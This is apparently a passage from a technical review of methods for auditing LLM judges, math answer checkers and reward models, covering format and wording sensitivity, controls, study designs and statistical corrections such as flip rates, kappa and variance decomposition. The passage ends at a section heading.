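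| Math-Verify, LaTeX setting | 31,266 | 79.9% | 100% | 79.9% |
| Math-Verify, plain-expression setting | 22,953 | 53.8% | 100% | about 42% |

The cascade compares the strings first, then the numerical values, then the algebra. Math-Verify is a Hugging Face library, and its two settings differ in the kind of expression it looks for. The settings disagreed on 49.9% of the rewrites, so a benchmark score can depend on a setting that papers seldom report.

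The contract matrix excludes different rewrites for different checkers, so Xin isn't quite right to describe the range from 53.8% to 95.2% as a result on identical inputs. On the full set, the range is slightly wider, and the string normaliser loses its lead. It rejected all 2,696 rewrites outside its contract, which were sets and unreduced fractions. It is therefore either the best of the four or about level with the cascade, depending on how much a developer expects it to handle. Xin acknowledges that the contracts are a judgement and publishes them so that others can disagree.

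The cascade accepted every rewrite on which it returned a verdict, so all its failures were crashes or other failures to parse the input. The string normaliser always returned a verdict, and its failures were all rejections. Xin presents these as opposite kinds of failure, and they do need different repairs, but the published counts imply that the two checkers failed on almost the same rewrites. If a training program gives zero reward for a crash, a model in training would receive almost the same rewards from either checker.

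### How much of the error is punctuation

Whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of failures in Math-Verify's LaTeX setting and 74.1% in its plain-expression setting. Both settings rejected one half written in LaTeX when a newline followed it. Earlier accounts had blamed difficulties with LaTeX grammar, which would be much harder to fix than a stray character at the end of an answer.

The 93.0% depends partly on the mix of edits, because half of the rewrites changed whitespace or punctuation. The failure rates give a fairer comparison. The LaTeX setting rejected 37.2% of the whitespace and punctuation rewrites and about 3% of the others. If whitespace and punctuation had made up a tenth of the test instead of half, they would still have caused most of the failures, but only roughly 60%.

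The string normaliser rejected only 4.4% of the same whitespace and punctuation rewrites. Its main weaknesses included rewrites of square roots (35.1% rejected) and conversions between fractions and decimals (25.4%). An answer format that works with one checker may therefore fail with another.

Answer markers made an even larger difference. The LaTeX setting accepted 75.1% of boxed answers, the plain-expression setting 8.0%, and the string normaliser none. When "The answer is" preceded the result, the three accepted 39.6%, 28.2% and 48.9%, respectively. Xin attributes these cases to differences in contract, since a complete grading program may remove the box or the words first. Replacing a checker without also replacing that earlier step can still cause a large share of correct answers to be rejected.

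Xin's figures don't measure error rates on real model outputs, because models don't produce all these variants equally often. The audit also doesn't estimate how much any benchmark score would change. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested real outputs in *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers*.

### Replacing the rules with a model

Huang and colleagues collected 8,000 responses to math problems from four language models. GPT-4o labelled each response as correct or incorrect, and its labels closely matched those of two people on a sample of 200. The researchers then tested three rule-based checkers, including Math-Verify, on the responses from one of the stronger models.

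When these rule-based checkers accepted an answer, it was correct more than 99% of the time, but they accepted only 86% of the correct answers on average, and 78% on the hardest of the four datasets. Stronger models had more of their correct answers rejected, because they solved more of the problems with complicated answers. Some rejections had causes other than separators. For example, recognising that "3 hours" and "180 minutes" are the same requires knowledge of units, so tidying punctuation would not help.

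A language model can often recognise such matches. Huang and colleagues tested several models on the answers that Math-Verify had rejected, about 17% of which were correct.

| Checker | Correct answers it recovered | Share of its acceptances that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, with no special training | 51% | 84% |
| xVerify-3B, trained as a checker | 78% | 90% |
| General-verifier, trained as a checker | 86% | 90% |

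These figures describe only the difficult cases that the rules had already rejected. In the researchers' hybrid design, the rule-based checker goes first and the model sees only the answers it rejects. On average, this design accepted about 3 percentage points more of the correct answers, and more than 98% of the answers it accepted were still correct. It also takes less computation than sending every answer to a model. The main danger is accepting wrong answers, as some model-based judges have accepted answers with no content at all.

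A developer can also train a checker to ignore differences in form. In *CompassVerifier*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had a language model write up to three equivalent versions of each reference formula, then used algebra software to confirm that the versions matched. This is close to Xin's method, but it produces training examples instead of test cases. They also reworded the checker's instructions and removed or replaced the tags that separate a model's reasoning from its answer, without changing the correct verdict.

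CompassVerifier-7B averaged 87.5% accuracy on a benchmark of difficult cases, most of which had already caused other models to disagree. The general model Qwen2.5-7B averaged 57.9%, and the much larger GPT-4.1 averaged 81.1%. Adding the equivalent formulas raised the 7-billion-parameter checker's accuracy from 84.0% to 86.7%. The study doesn't report the effect of the reworded instructions and altered tags separately from that of the rest of the training.

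The error patterns that Liu and colleagues collected also show that an answer can be equivalent to the reference and still be wrong. If a question asks for an expression in its simplest form, a checker should reject an answer that equals the reference but isn't simplified. Unreduced fractions are one category in Xin's audit, and a checker would have good reason to reject them on some questions, but that reason doesn't apply to a full stop or a line break.

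A model-based checker is also sensitive to its instructions, unlike a rule-based checker. Liu and colleagues ran several checkers on a second benchmark, VerifyBench, with two prompts. The first was a prompt they had written, except that xVerify and a checker from Tencent each got the prompt used in their own training. The second came with the benchmark.

| Checker | Accuracy with the first prompt | Accuracy with the benchmark's prompt |
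|---|---|---|
| CompassVerifier-3B | 87.4% | 86.2% |
| CompassVerifier-7B | 88.1% | 86.0% |
| CompassVerifier-32B | 89.7% | 86.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 81.8% | 78.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 78.8% | 72.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 78.5% | 63.0% |
| xVerify-8B | 83.2% | No usable result |
| Tencent-Qwen2.5-7B-RLVR | 82.4% | No usable result |

A change of instruction can therefore affect a judge even when it has the reference answer. The two prompts may differ in more than wording, and there is no repeat baseline, so we can't tell from the table how much a harmless rewording would change. But the failures of xVerify and the Tencent checker are too large to be noise. According to Liu and colleagues, neither could follow the unfamiliar instructions. They had learned to recognise equivalent answers well, but only when the request came in the form used in training.

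## Building a test set in which only the form changes

To show that a change of form caused a change of verdict, an audit has to rule out other explanations before the first call. Building the test set takes six steps:

1. Fix the verifier's version and settings.
2. Choose one factor to vary: the question, the judge instruction, the answers or the separators.
3. Write the variants.
4. Show that their content is unchanged.
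5. Add controls, which are items where the auditor knows in advance how a good verifier should behave.
6. Record every call.

### Fixing the verifier and the factor

*LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) defines a judge by six parts: the exact model weights, the chat template, the grading instructions, the settings for choosing tokens, the parser (the program that reads the verdict out of the reply) and the software that serves the model. Changing any of them creates a different judge, even if the model's name stays the same.

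With a commercial model, the auditor can fix only some of these parts, because nobody outside the provider can check which weights a model name refers to. Names ending in "latest" are worse, since the provider can switch them to a new model at any time. JudgeSense used two such names among its 25 judges, although Bellibatlu and colleagues describe every name as pinned to a fixed version. They saved the model name that the provider returned with each call, which would reveal some unannounced changes.

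Output limits matter too. The first version of JudgeSense limited every judge to 20 tokens. DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, so the limit could cut off that reasoning and leave the parser to extract a verdict from incomplete text. The rebuilt version allows 1,024 tokens.

The timing of the calls also needs planning. If all the calls with one wording run on Monday and all those with another run on Tuesday, the effect of a server update in between will look like an effect of wording. Usami and colleagues randomized the schedule in advance and spread the calls over twelve blocks of time, balancing instructions and answer orders.

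Varying a single factor is hard. In JudgeSense's relevance task, the query starts 46% of the way through one instruction template and 9% of the way through another, so switching between them changes the query's position as well as the wording. An auditor who wants to isolate wording should keep the query in the same position. An auditor who wants to know what happens when a colleague writes the prompt from scratch may let both vary, but should then describe the result as the effect of a new prompt.

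### Three ways to make the variants

| Method | What it guarantees | What can still go wrong | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed templates | Every item gets the same change, and people can read every template | One faulty template spoils all its items, and the results cover only a few wordings | Careful writing and reading, once |
| Rule-based edits | A program can confirm that nothing else changed | The rules cover few kinds of change and can't rephrase a sentence naturally | Almost nothing per item |
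| Model rewrites checked by people | Natural variety, with as much certainty about meaning as the checking provides | Meaning, length or difficulty can shift without the checkers noticing | A model call and reading time for every item |

Rule-based edits give the strongest guarantee that only the form changes, and in mathematics they can ensure that two answers are equal, as in Xin's audit. For a layout edit to ordinary prose, a program can delete all the whitespace from both versions and check that the remaining characters match. That check isn't enough for Python code, where indentation affects what a program does.

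Rewrites produced by a model need more checking, and a simple program can do the first pass. *Does the Judge Prefer English?* (2026) tested judges on 419 items in English, in Chinese and in versions that switch between the two. A program checked the items for empty fields, severe shortening and large changes in how many numbers the text contained. It flagged 19 items, and the study reports results with and without them. Such a program doesn't check meaning, so it may flag a correct conversion of units and will miss a mistranslated verb.

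A second language model can compare meanings, but it may still overlook a difference that ruins the test, as happened with JudgeSense.

### How JudgeSense went wrong

The first version of JudgeSense, from April 2026, had five instructions for judging factual accuracy. For four of them, the correct answer for an accurate response was YES. The fifth was worded as a check for errors, so the correct answer for an accurate response was NO. A judge that answered correctly under both wordings therefore appeared to have changed its verdict.

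Bellibatlu and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini whether each pair of prompts was equivalent, and it rejected only 6 of the 125 factuality pairs. On the remaining pairs, all nine judges seemed to flip about 37% of the time, mostly because of the fifth instruction. GPT-4o mini's answers were reasonable, since both kinds of instruction ask for the same judgement. But the replies have opposite meanings, and the question didn't mention replies.

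The flip rates revealed the fault because they hardly varied across the nine models. Different models are unlikely to share a weakness to almost exactly the same degree, so such uniform rates probably come from the test.

In the relevance and preference tasks, the correct answer always came first. Eight of the nine judges chose A every time, which gave them perfect stability scores, but the test couldn't distinguish excellent judges from ones that ignored the answers altogether. The items also hadn't come from the datasets that the paper named as their sources.

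In the rebuilt version, every instruction for a task uses the same replies with the same meanings, each answer pair appears in both orders, and every item has a record of its source. A judge that always replies A now gets 50%. But the rebuild introduced new faults, which Bellibatlu and colleagues found and describe:

- The program that assigned instructions to items rotated in step with the alternation of correct and incorrect statements. The pair of instructions attached to an item therefore gave away the right answer.
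- Some answers appeared in several comparisons with contradictory labels. A judge that reasoned correctly and consistently would have been wrong, by those labels, on nearly half the preference items.
- People had preferred the longer answer in about 70% of the comparisons, so the researchers removed items until the longer answer won exactly half. The way they chose the items left 16% unanimous votes in one group and 54% in the other. A judge that was good at close calls would have looked biased about length.

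Each fault had passed every check in place at the time. Bellibatlu and colleagues found them by asking what score a program with no understanding could get. On the released items, always choosing the longer text scores 48% on relevance and 51% on preference. Choosing the passage that shares more words with the query scores 54%, with a 95% interval from 48% to 60%. These checks need no model calls, so they can be run in every audit.

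The rebuilt test set still lacks good evidence that its paired instructions are equivalent. A program confirmed that the two instructions in each pair allow the same replies, don't reverse their meaning and name the same quality. It can't confirm that "factually correct" and "accurate" mean the same to a judge, or that both set the same standard. Language models had earlier approved every pair unanimously, but Bellibatlu and colleagues disregard that check because the models consulted the generating code and its tests instead of judging the pairs as shown.

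They also warn that one phrasing may be more common in a model's training data. This difference could cause sensitivity to wording, so an audit shouldn't try to remove it. The question of meaning is easier to settle because there are only forty pairs of instructions, and several people who haven't seen the results could read them all.

### Controls

**Identical repeats.** Sending the same input again gives the repeat baseline. The auditor should do this for every wording, because one may produce noisier verdicts than another. On JudgeSense's relevance task, Claude Sonnet 4.5's repeated verdicts matched 89% of the time with one wording and 69% with the other, partly because of unreadable replies.

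Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, also used repeated calls to test the analysis itself. They labelled identical prompts as different wordings and ran the usual calculation. The true effect of wording was zero, but with two calls per combination the uncorrected calculation gave a positive effect, because it treated chance differences between small samples as differences between wordings.

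A judge that compares answers should see each pair **in both orders**, and the parser should map "A" and "B" back to the answers they stand for. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found that reversing the order changed 32% of verdicts for a small Qwen3 judge and 15% for MiniMax-M2.7. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026) found rates of 47% to 63% for three small open-weight judges of translations. By comparison, a judge that chose at random would change about half its verdicts.

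With only one order, neither repeats nor rewording would expose a judge that always picks the first answer.

**Duplicate answers.** If a judge may declare a tie, it should do so when the two answers are identical. Usami and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B declared a tie on all 40 identical pairs of ordinary text but picked a winner in all 80 trials with empty or blank answers. Pooling the trials would give a failure rate of 67% and hide this difference, so blank answers need a separate count.

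**Changes that should alter the verdict.** A judge that called every pair a tie would pass the duplicate test but be useless. Usami and colleagues therefore also tested items where one answer was known to be better. On 102 items from RewardBench 2, two Qwen judges never preferred one copy of a duplicated answer over the other. With a neutral instruction, they chose the better of two different answers 82% and 87% of the time. A stricter instruction lowered these rates to 59% and 79%, with ties counted as misses, while the duplicate results stayed perfect.

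### Deliberately wrong answers

Answer checkers need similar controls, especially when their verdicts serve as training rewards. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) used fuzzing, which tests software with many deliberately awkward inputs. Ray ran each input, labelled as correct or incorrect, through both a checker with planted bugs and a stricter version. One bug made a mathematics checker accept the first number it found anywhere in a response.

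| Task | Correct inputs per run | Wrong inputs per run | Wrong inputs accepted by buggy checker | Accepted by strict checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 80 | 120 | 83% | 0% |
| Calls to software tools | 0 | 500 | 87% | 0% |
| Short programs | 0 | 100 | 56% | 0% |

The strict checkers' zeros are less impressive for the last two tasks because those sets contained no correct inputs, so a checker that rejected everything would also have scored zero. In a separate test, one existing library, jsonschema, accepted none of 80 wrong tool calls, but only because it couldn't parse any of them. Like Xin, Ray therefore reports coverage beside the error rate. In a small additional test of programs, the strict checker accepted all 4 correct ones and rejected all 16 wrong ones.

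The controls' labels must also be indisputable. Ray tested Math-Verify on 60 mathematics answers labelled wrong, and it accepted 10. All 10 gave the correct value in a sentence but lacked the final-answer marker that Ray's stricter rules required. Whether Math-Verify made a mistake depends on whether the task required the marker. An answer with a wrong number would be a better control than one that only lacks the marker.

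### The Judge Reliability Harness

*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source tool from the research institute RAND that automates many of these tests. According to RAND's *Reliability Tests*, three of the tool's tests change only layout, by adding blank lines, scattering extra spaces within sentences or indenting lines. Others paraphrase, lengthen or shorten a response, or repeat it unchanged. A label-flip test reverses the response's substance, so the verdict should change.

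Dev and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick as judges. On Persuade, the judges scored school essays from 1 to 6. On HarmBench and Fortress, they made mostly yes-or-no decisions about harmful content and misuse. The table gives the average share of verdicts that matched the expected label.

| Test | Persuade | HarmBench | Fortress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged repeat | 37.5% | 68.2% | 83.3% |
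| Blank lines | 35.0% | 61.7% | 72.5% |
| Extra spaces | 52.5% | 55.0% | 82.5% |
| Indentation | 40.0% | 50.0% | 80.0% |
| Paraphrase | 60.0% | 71.7% | 57.5% |
| Longer version | 42.5% | 76.7% | 65.0% |
| Shorter version | 47.5% | – | 72.5% |
| Label flip | – | 63.3% | 50.0% |

A layout edit had the lowest mean score on two of the three benchmarks, and Dev and colleagues conclude that judges handle changes in meaning or wording better than changes in formatting. The first row makes this doubtful. On Persuade, the judges matched the expected score only 37.5% of the time when nothing had changed, so the 35% for blank lines is almost no evidence about the effect of layout. The score measures agreement with a label, so to measure stability, the harness would have to compare each verdict with the same judge's verdict on the original text.

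The HarmBench results are more suggestive, with scores of 50% for indented text and 68% for unchanged text. But the study used only about ten items per test. HarmBench probably had 15, because its scores are multiples of one fifteenth in every test except the repeat, so the 18-point gap would be fewer than three items per judge. With ten items, a judge that gets five right has a 95% interval of roughly 24% to 76%. Averaging four judges reduces this uncertainty less than it might seem to, because they all saw the same items.

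Another weakness of the variants is that GPT-4o mini wrote them. Dev and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro check them and people do a final review, but a few lines of code could have inserted the blank lines and proved that every word was intact.

Human review did matter on the fourth benchmark, AgentHarm, which consists of records of AI agents at work. Reviewers had to correct 14 of the 16 records into which the harness was meant to insert rule violations. The judges then caught 69% to 88% of the violations, and passed 75% to 94% of another 16 records that followed the rules. Both figures are needed because a judge that passed every record would score 0% on the first test and 100% on the second.

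### A design with 4,800 calls

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether the wording of a judge instruction affects which of two answers wins. The auditor collects 200 answer pairs, each from a different question, and writes six wordings of the instruction. The judge sees every pair under every wording, in both orders, twice:

200 pairs × 6 wordings × 2 orders × 2 repeats = 4,800 calls

Each pair gets 24 calls, two for each of the 12 combinations of wording and order. The two calls for each combination are identical, so comparing them gives the repeat baseline. Comparing wordings within one order shows the effect of wording, and comparing orders within one wording shows the effect of position.

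The grid can also reveal an interaction, such as a wording that makes the judge favour the first answer more strongly. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measurement, explains that interactions can't be separated from chance without repeated trials. The correction that Feng and colleagues use needs at least two calls per combination.

The controls are forty pairs of duplicate answers and forty pairs with a serious error inserted into the better answer. Running each pair once under every wording and order adds 960 calls. For a reward model, the auditor would reword the questions instead. Six wordings of each question would still take 4,800 calls, because each of the two answers needs a separate call.

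In this crossed design, every item appears with every wording. JudgeSense instead uses a nested design, where each item gets only one of ten possible pairs of wordings. With two wordings, two orders and two repeats, an item needs 8 calls, so the same 4,800 calls would cover 600 items.

Both designs can estimate how often rewording changes a verdict, and the nested one can do so on a wider range of items. But the nested design can't show which wording is least stable. If verdicts flip more often on the items with wording 3, the cause may be the wording, or the answers in those items may be closer in quality. A crossed design removes this ambiguity because it tests every wording on the same items. It can also show whether a wording that is stable on one kind of item is less stable on another.

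In either design, six wordings don't represent everything a developer might write. Feng and colleagues tested 48 wordings of the instruction on 40 items, in both orders and with four repeats, which took 15,360 calls per judge at each temperature setting. They then checked their main result on 24 new wordings and 320 new items.

Extra calls can't make up for a narrow choice of items either. JudgeSense's 250 relevance items come from only 50 topics, and its 250 coherence items from 92 documents. Items from the same source tend to give similar results, so the auditor should record each item's source.

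### What a report must state

A reader should be able to reconstruct the test and recount the results. That requires:

- all six parts of the verifier's configuration, the dates of the calls and the model name returned with each one;
- the source of every item, and how many items the auditor removed and why;
- the full text of every variant, who or what wrote it, who checked it and how many variants failed the check;
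- which wordings, orders and repeats each item received;
- the results of every control, beside the main result;
- the raw replies, the parsing rule, and the number of valid, refused and unreadable replies for each variant;
- which rules and thresholds the auditor set before seeing any results.

The harness helps with the first item by saving the combined configuration of each run, as RAND's *Judge Reliability Harness Overview* describes.

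The parsing rule can distort a result badly, and it is easy to omit. Yang and colleagues had pairs of judges debate which answer was better. When their program couldn't read a verdict, it recorded A in the first round and kept the previous verdict in later rounds. Accuracy rose by as much as 32 points between the first round and the last. The program hadn't saved the raw replies or the parsing failures, so the researchers couldn't tell how much of the rise came from the debate and how much from replies that had become readable.

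Researchers also differ in how they handle invalid replies. Bellibatlu and colleagues count an unreadable reply as a disagreement and exclude refusals. Feng and colleagues keep invalid replies as a separate outcome. Usami and colleagues withhold a judge's results if more than 1% of its replies are invalid, and they excluded one judge that had picked the better answer 98% of the time.

How invalid replies are counted matters most when they are common, as they were for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on JudgeSense's relevance task. A program that treated the model's refusals as formatting errors would report a formatting failure rate of 41.7%. Excluding the refusals leaves the model's agreement across the two wordings uncertain, since it could be anywhere from 49% to 75% depending on what the model would have decided in those cases.

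## Separating the effect of a change from chance

Two hypothetical judges compare answers A and B to the same question. Across an auditor's many wordings of the instruction, each judge picks A half the time. The random judge has a 50% chance of picking A under every wording. The wording-driven judge always picks A under half of the wordings and always picks B under the other half.

Suppose one judge picks its verdict at random on every call, while another always gives the same verdict for a given wording, with half of the wordings favoring each answer. If the auditor draws two wordings at random and sends each one once, the verdicts differ half the time for both judges. The auditor still needs to treat the judges differently, because repeating one wording many times would show that the random judge has no preference, but the wording-driven judge would give the same verdict every time, and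 the next wording might reverse it. Feng and colleagues start from this pair of judges and work out how to tell them apart with a limited number of calls.

### Flip rate, kappa and the repeat baseline

The flip rate is the share of items whose verdict differs between two versions, and agreement is one minus the flip rate. Both depend on how lopsided the verdicts are. Suppose a safety judge labels 90% of answers safe under each of two wordings. Even if the two sets of verdicts were unrelated, they would agree on 82% of the answers (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1).

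Cohen's kappa allows for this by measuring how far agreement exceeds chance, as a share of the most it could exceed it:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the safety judge's verdicts agree on 84% of the answers and chance agreement is 82%, kappa is 0.02/0.18, or 0.11. For a judge that labels half of the answers safe, chance agreement is 50%, so 84% agreement gives a kappa of 0.68. An auditor should report both the flip rate and kappa, because the flip rate measures how often a user would see a verdict change, while kappa can be low even when very few verdicts change.

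On a rating scale, kappa can also give partial credit when two ratings are close but not equal. With quadratic weights, a change of one point counts a sixteenth as much as a change of four. Bellibatlu and colleagues used quadratic weights for the coherence ratings in JudgeSense. Gemma 4 31B gave the same rating under both wordings for 84.8% of the summaries, but its weighted kappa was 0.94 because most of the changes in its ratings were small.

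The two imaginary judges both have a kappa of zero, so kappa can't distinguish them. Over many such questions, each agrees with itself across wordings half the time, which is also the chance rate. The repeat baseline distinguishes them because, with an unchanged prompt, the random judge still flips half the time and the wording-driven judge never does. Subtracting that baseline from the flip rate across wordings leaves 0 points for the random judge and 50 for the wording-driven one.

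### Why a noisy judge can look insensitive

A judge's randomness can hide the effect of wording even after we subtract the rate at which its ratings change on a repeated prompt. In the JudgeSense results above, one version of DeepSeek V4 Flash changed 37.2% of its coherence ratings between wordings and 37.0% when it received the same prompt again, a difference of 0.2 percentage points.

Bellibatlu and colleagues give a formula that explains how. If a judge returns verdict k with probability pₖ under one wording and qₖ under the other, the expected excess is

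½ Σ (pₖ − qₖ)²

Suppose the judge picks A 60% of the time under the first wording and 40% under the second. The excess is ½ × (0.2² + 0.2²) = 0.04, or 4 points. A judge with the same leanings but no randomness would always pick A under the first wording and B under the second, for an excess of 100 points.

A small excess is therefore reassuring only if the judge rarely gives different verdicts on an identical prompt. In a pilot that Bellibatlu and colleagues discarded, one wrong setting had lowered repeat agreement to 86.4%, and the effect of wording disappeared entirely. They set their 90% cut-off because of that pilot.

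### Splitting disagreement into four parts

A judge that compares answers can also change its verdict when the order of the answers is reversed. Feng and colleagues therefore test every wording in both orders and separate the disagreements by source. They count a tie as a separate verdict.

Take two calls on the same item, each with a wording and an order drawn at random. The probability that the verdicts differ is the total disagreement, and it splits exactly:

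U_total = U_wording + U_order + U_interaction + U_call

U_call is the probability that two calls with the same wording and order disagree. Feng and colleagues calculate U_wording by averaging each wording's verdict probabilities over the two orders, taking the squared distance between each average and the overall probabilities, and averaging those squared distances over the wordings. They calculate U_order the same way, with wording and order swapped. The interaction covers what remains, such as a wording making a judge favour the first answer more strongly than other wordings do.

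Both imaginary judges have overall probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, so each has a total disagreement of 1 − (0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.5. The random judge has those same probabilities under every wording, so its wording component is 0 and its call component is 0.5. The wording-driven judge has probabilities of 1 and 0 under some wordings and 0 and 1 under the others. Either way, the squared distance from the overall probabilities is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, so its wording component is 0.5 and its call component is 0.

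Real judges mix the sources. The table below gives an invented judge's probability of choosing answer 1.

| | Answer 1 shown first | Answer 1 shown second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.70 |
| Wording 2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.40 |
| Average | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.55 |

Here the wording component is 0.045, the order component 0.125, the interaction 0.005 and the call component 0.320. They add up to 0.495, which equals 1 − (0.55² + 0.45²). Two random calls to this judge would therefore disagree about half the time. Most of that disagreement is due to chance, and order contributes more than wording.

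JudgeSense uses a different scale. It always compares two different wordings, whereas two wordings drawn at random are the same half the time. With two wordings and no order to vary, the excess flip rate is therefore exactly twice the wording component, so the average coherence loss of 0.181 corresponds to a wording component of about 0.09.

### The bias in the naive estimate

An auditor never sees the probabilities in such a table, only a few verdicts for each combination. The naive approach treats the observed frequencies as the probabilities. This exaggerates the effect of wording, because a random judge that answers twice under each wording will pick A twice under some and never under others. With K wordings, both orders and R calls per combination, Feng and colleagues show that the naive wording estimate is too high by an average of

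(K − 1) U_call / (2KR)

With six wordings, two repeats and a call component of 0.4, the bias is 5 × 0.4 / 24, or about 0.083, so a judge unaffected by wording would appear to have a wording component of that size. Testing only one order instead of two would double the bias to 0.167. More repeats reduce the bias, but more wordings don't, because (K − 1)/K only gets closer to 1.

The correction estimates how often a judge agrees with itself by comparing each call only with other calls. In this balanced design, this is equivalent to estimating U_call from the repeats and subtracting the bias. The method is equivalent to a classical correction in the analysis of variance. A corrected estimate can fall slightly below zero when the true value is near zero. Feng and colleagues keep the negative values because rounding them to zero would reintroduce an upward bias in the average.

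They checked the correction in two ways. First, they used the control with identical prompts described earlier, where the true wording effect is zero. For a Qwen judge, the naive estimate of the wording effect was 0.041 and the corrected estimate was −0.005. Second, they compared estimates from a few repeats with estimates from a separate set of 16 repeats per combination. With two repeats, the average error per item was 0.037 for the naive estimate and 0.016 for the corrected one.

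The correction can change which judge looks more sensitive. On 50 items with six wordings and four repeats, the naive estimates of sensitivity were 0.025 for Qwen3.6 and 0.019 for Gemma 3, but the corrected estimates were 0.005 and 0.018. The bias formula implies a call component of about 0.19 for Qwen and under 0.02 for Gemma, so most of Qwen's apparent sensitivity was chance.

The reversal in the judges' order is well supported for these 50 items and six wordings, since the 95% interval for the difference between the judges runs from −0.021 to −0.004 and excludes zero. It is only likely to hold for other items. When Feng and colleagues also allowed for a different choice of items, the interval ran from −0.026 to +0.0005, which just includes zero.

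### When lower temperature raises the wording component

Developers often run judges at temperature zero to make their verdicts more repeatable. At temperature one, a model samples from its own probabilities. Feng and colleagues compared the two settings using 48 wordings of the instruction. The naive estimate did not show the main result.

| Qwen3.6-27B | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
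| Call component | 0.354 | 0.006 |
| Wording component, corrected | 0.011 | 0.054 |
| Wording component, naive | 0.055 | 0.055 |
| Order component | 0.055 | 0.178 |

Qwen's calls became almost perfectly repeatable, while its wording component rose to 4.8 times its earlier value (interval 3.3 to 8.5). The naive estimate didn't change because the bias fell by almost exactly as much as the real effect grew. Gemma 4 31B's corrected wording component rose less, by 0.014. Both increases recurred in fresh calls and with new items and wordings.

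The earlier example of a judge with mild leanings shows how this can happen. Suppose one wording gives A a 60% chance and another gives it 40%. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.2 stretches these to about 88% and 12%, and at zero the judge always picks A under one wording and B under the other. The wording component rises from 0.02 to 0.29 to 0.5, and the call component falls from 0.48 to 0.21 to 0. If a is the size of the log-odds under each wording and T is the temperature, the wording component is

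U_wording = ½ tanh²(a / 2T)

and the two components always add up to 0.5. The judge's leanings haven't changed, but the lower temperature has turned random disagreement into disagreement that depends on the wording. If both wordings had leaned towards A, both would have settled on A, and the wording component would have gone to zero.

Temperature zero can still be a reasonable choice. For Qwen, it raised the chance that two single calls with different wordings agree from 57% to 71%, so anyone making one call per item gets a steadier judge. Repeating the same prompt and taking the majority removes much of the remaining disagreement at temperature one, but achieves almost nothing at temperature zero, because the judge will return the same wording-dependent verdict again.

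The increase appeared in all four types of wording that Feng and colleagues tested, which include changes of vocabulary and changes in the order of clauses. They haven't yet had people check that the wordings keep the same meaning, though they plan to, so a few may ask for slightly different things. Such differences could inflate the wording component at both temperatures, but they wouldn't easily explain the increase in the set that only rearranges the same five sentences.

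### How ties change the conclusion

Whether a lower temperature improves decisions depends on how ties are handled. Feng and colleagues combined the votes from four calls to the judge, using two wordings and showing the answers in both orders for each. Under their strict rule, the judge abstains unless one answer has the most votes, and an abstention doesn't count as correct. Under the alternative rule, a coin flip decides two-two splits.

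The share of Qwen's votes that split two against two rose from 19.1% at temperature one to 38.8% at temperature zero. With this change, accuracy on the same verdicts fell by 1.9 points under the strict rule but rose by 8.0 points under the coin rule. The coin rule gets half of the ties right on average and the strict rule gets none, so the gap of 9.8 points is half the increase in ties.

On these 40 items, neither the fall nor the rise is clearly different from zero, but the gap between the rules is clearly above zero, with an interval from 1.7 to 18.0 points. Across 240 pooled items, the gain under the coin rule was 2.9 points, with an interval from 1.0 to 4.7.

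The extra ties come mainly from position bias. If a judge always chooses the answer shown first, a vote balanced over both orders splits evenly. In five sets of votes at temperature zero, Qwen had 929 ties, and in 905 of them all four calls picked the answer shown first.

Under the strict rule, lowering the temperature from one to zero also reduced Qwen's wrong decisions by 12.8 points and increased its abstentions by 14.7 points. On these estimates, temperature zero is better overall if an abstention is less than about 87% as bad as a wrong decision. The evidence for this is firm only if an abstention is less than about 17% as bad. The tie rule can change the sign of the result, so an audit that reports accuracy without it is incomplete.

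### Testing reward models with Reward Auditor

A reward model normally gives the same input almost the same score each time, so repeating calls matters less. The main source of chance is the choice of items, because a change may raise the margin on some pairs and lower it on others. *Reward Auditor*, presented at ICML 2026, tests whether the average shift is larger than this variation alone would produce.

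For each pair, the method uses the Bradley-Terry formula to convert the margin into a confidence, so a margin of 1 in favour of the better answer becomes 0.73. It then subtracts the confidence after a change from the confidence before it, so a positive difference means that confidence fell. The effect size is the mean of these differences divided by their standard deviation. An average drop of 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.25 gives an effect size of 0.2.

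To get a p-value, the method assumes that the change had no systematic effect, so each difference was as likely to be positive as negative. It repeatedly flips the signs at random and counts how often the result is at least as extreme as the observed one.

Suppose confidence fell by 0.12, 0.08, 0.05 and 0.03 in four pairs and rose by 0.02 in a fifth, for a net drop of 0.26. Of the 32 possible sign patterns, only two give a net drop of at least 0.26: the observed one and the one where all five fall. The p-value is 2/32, or about 0.06.

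With hundreds of pairs there are too many patterns to list, so the method samples B of them. If c of the samples are at least as extreme as the real result, then

p = (c + 1) / (B + 1)

With 999 samples and c = 12, p is (12 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.013. Adding one to each count includes the real result among the patterns, so the p-value is never zero. It also keeps the false-alarm rate at or below the stated level. Using c/B instead, with 100 samples and a 5% threshold, would produce a false alarm 5.9% of the time.

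The test detects only falls in confidence. Adding Markdown to the answers raised the confidence of Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B with an effect size of 0.49. This shift is larger than any fall the audit marked as significant for that model, except the one from translation, but the audit doesn't count it as a problem because it is a rise.

Average confidence can also fall when margins become more spread out, even if the average margin stays the same. Suppose a margin of 3 becomes 5 for half the pairs and 1 for the other half. The average margin is still 3, but average confidence falls from 0.95 to 0.86, because confidence was already near its maximum of 1 and could rise only slightly. A fall in average confidence therefore doesn't show that a change favours the worse answer, or that any ranking flipped.

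### What the audit of 26 reward models found

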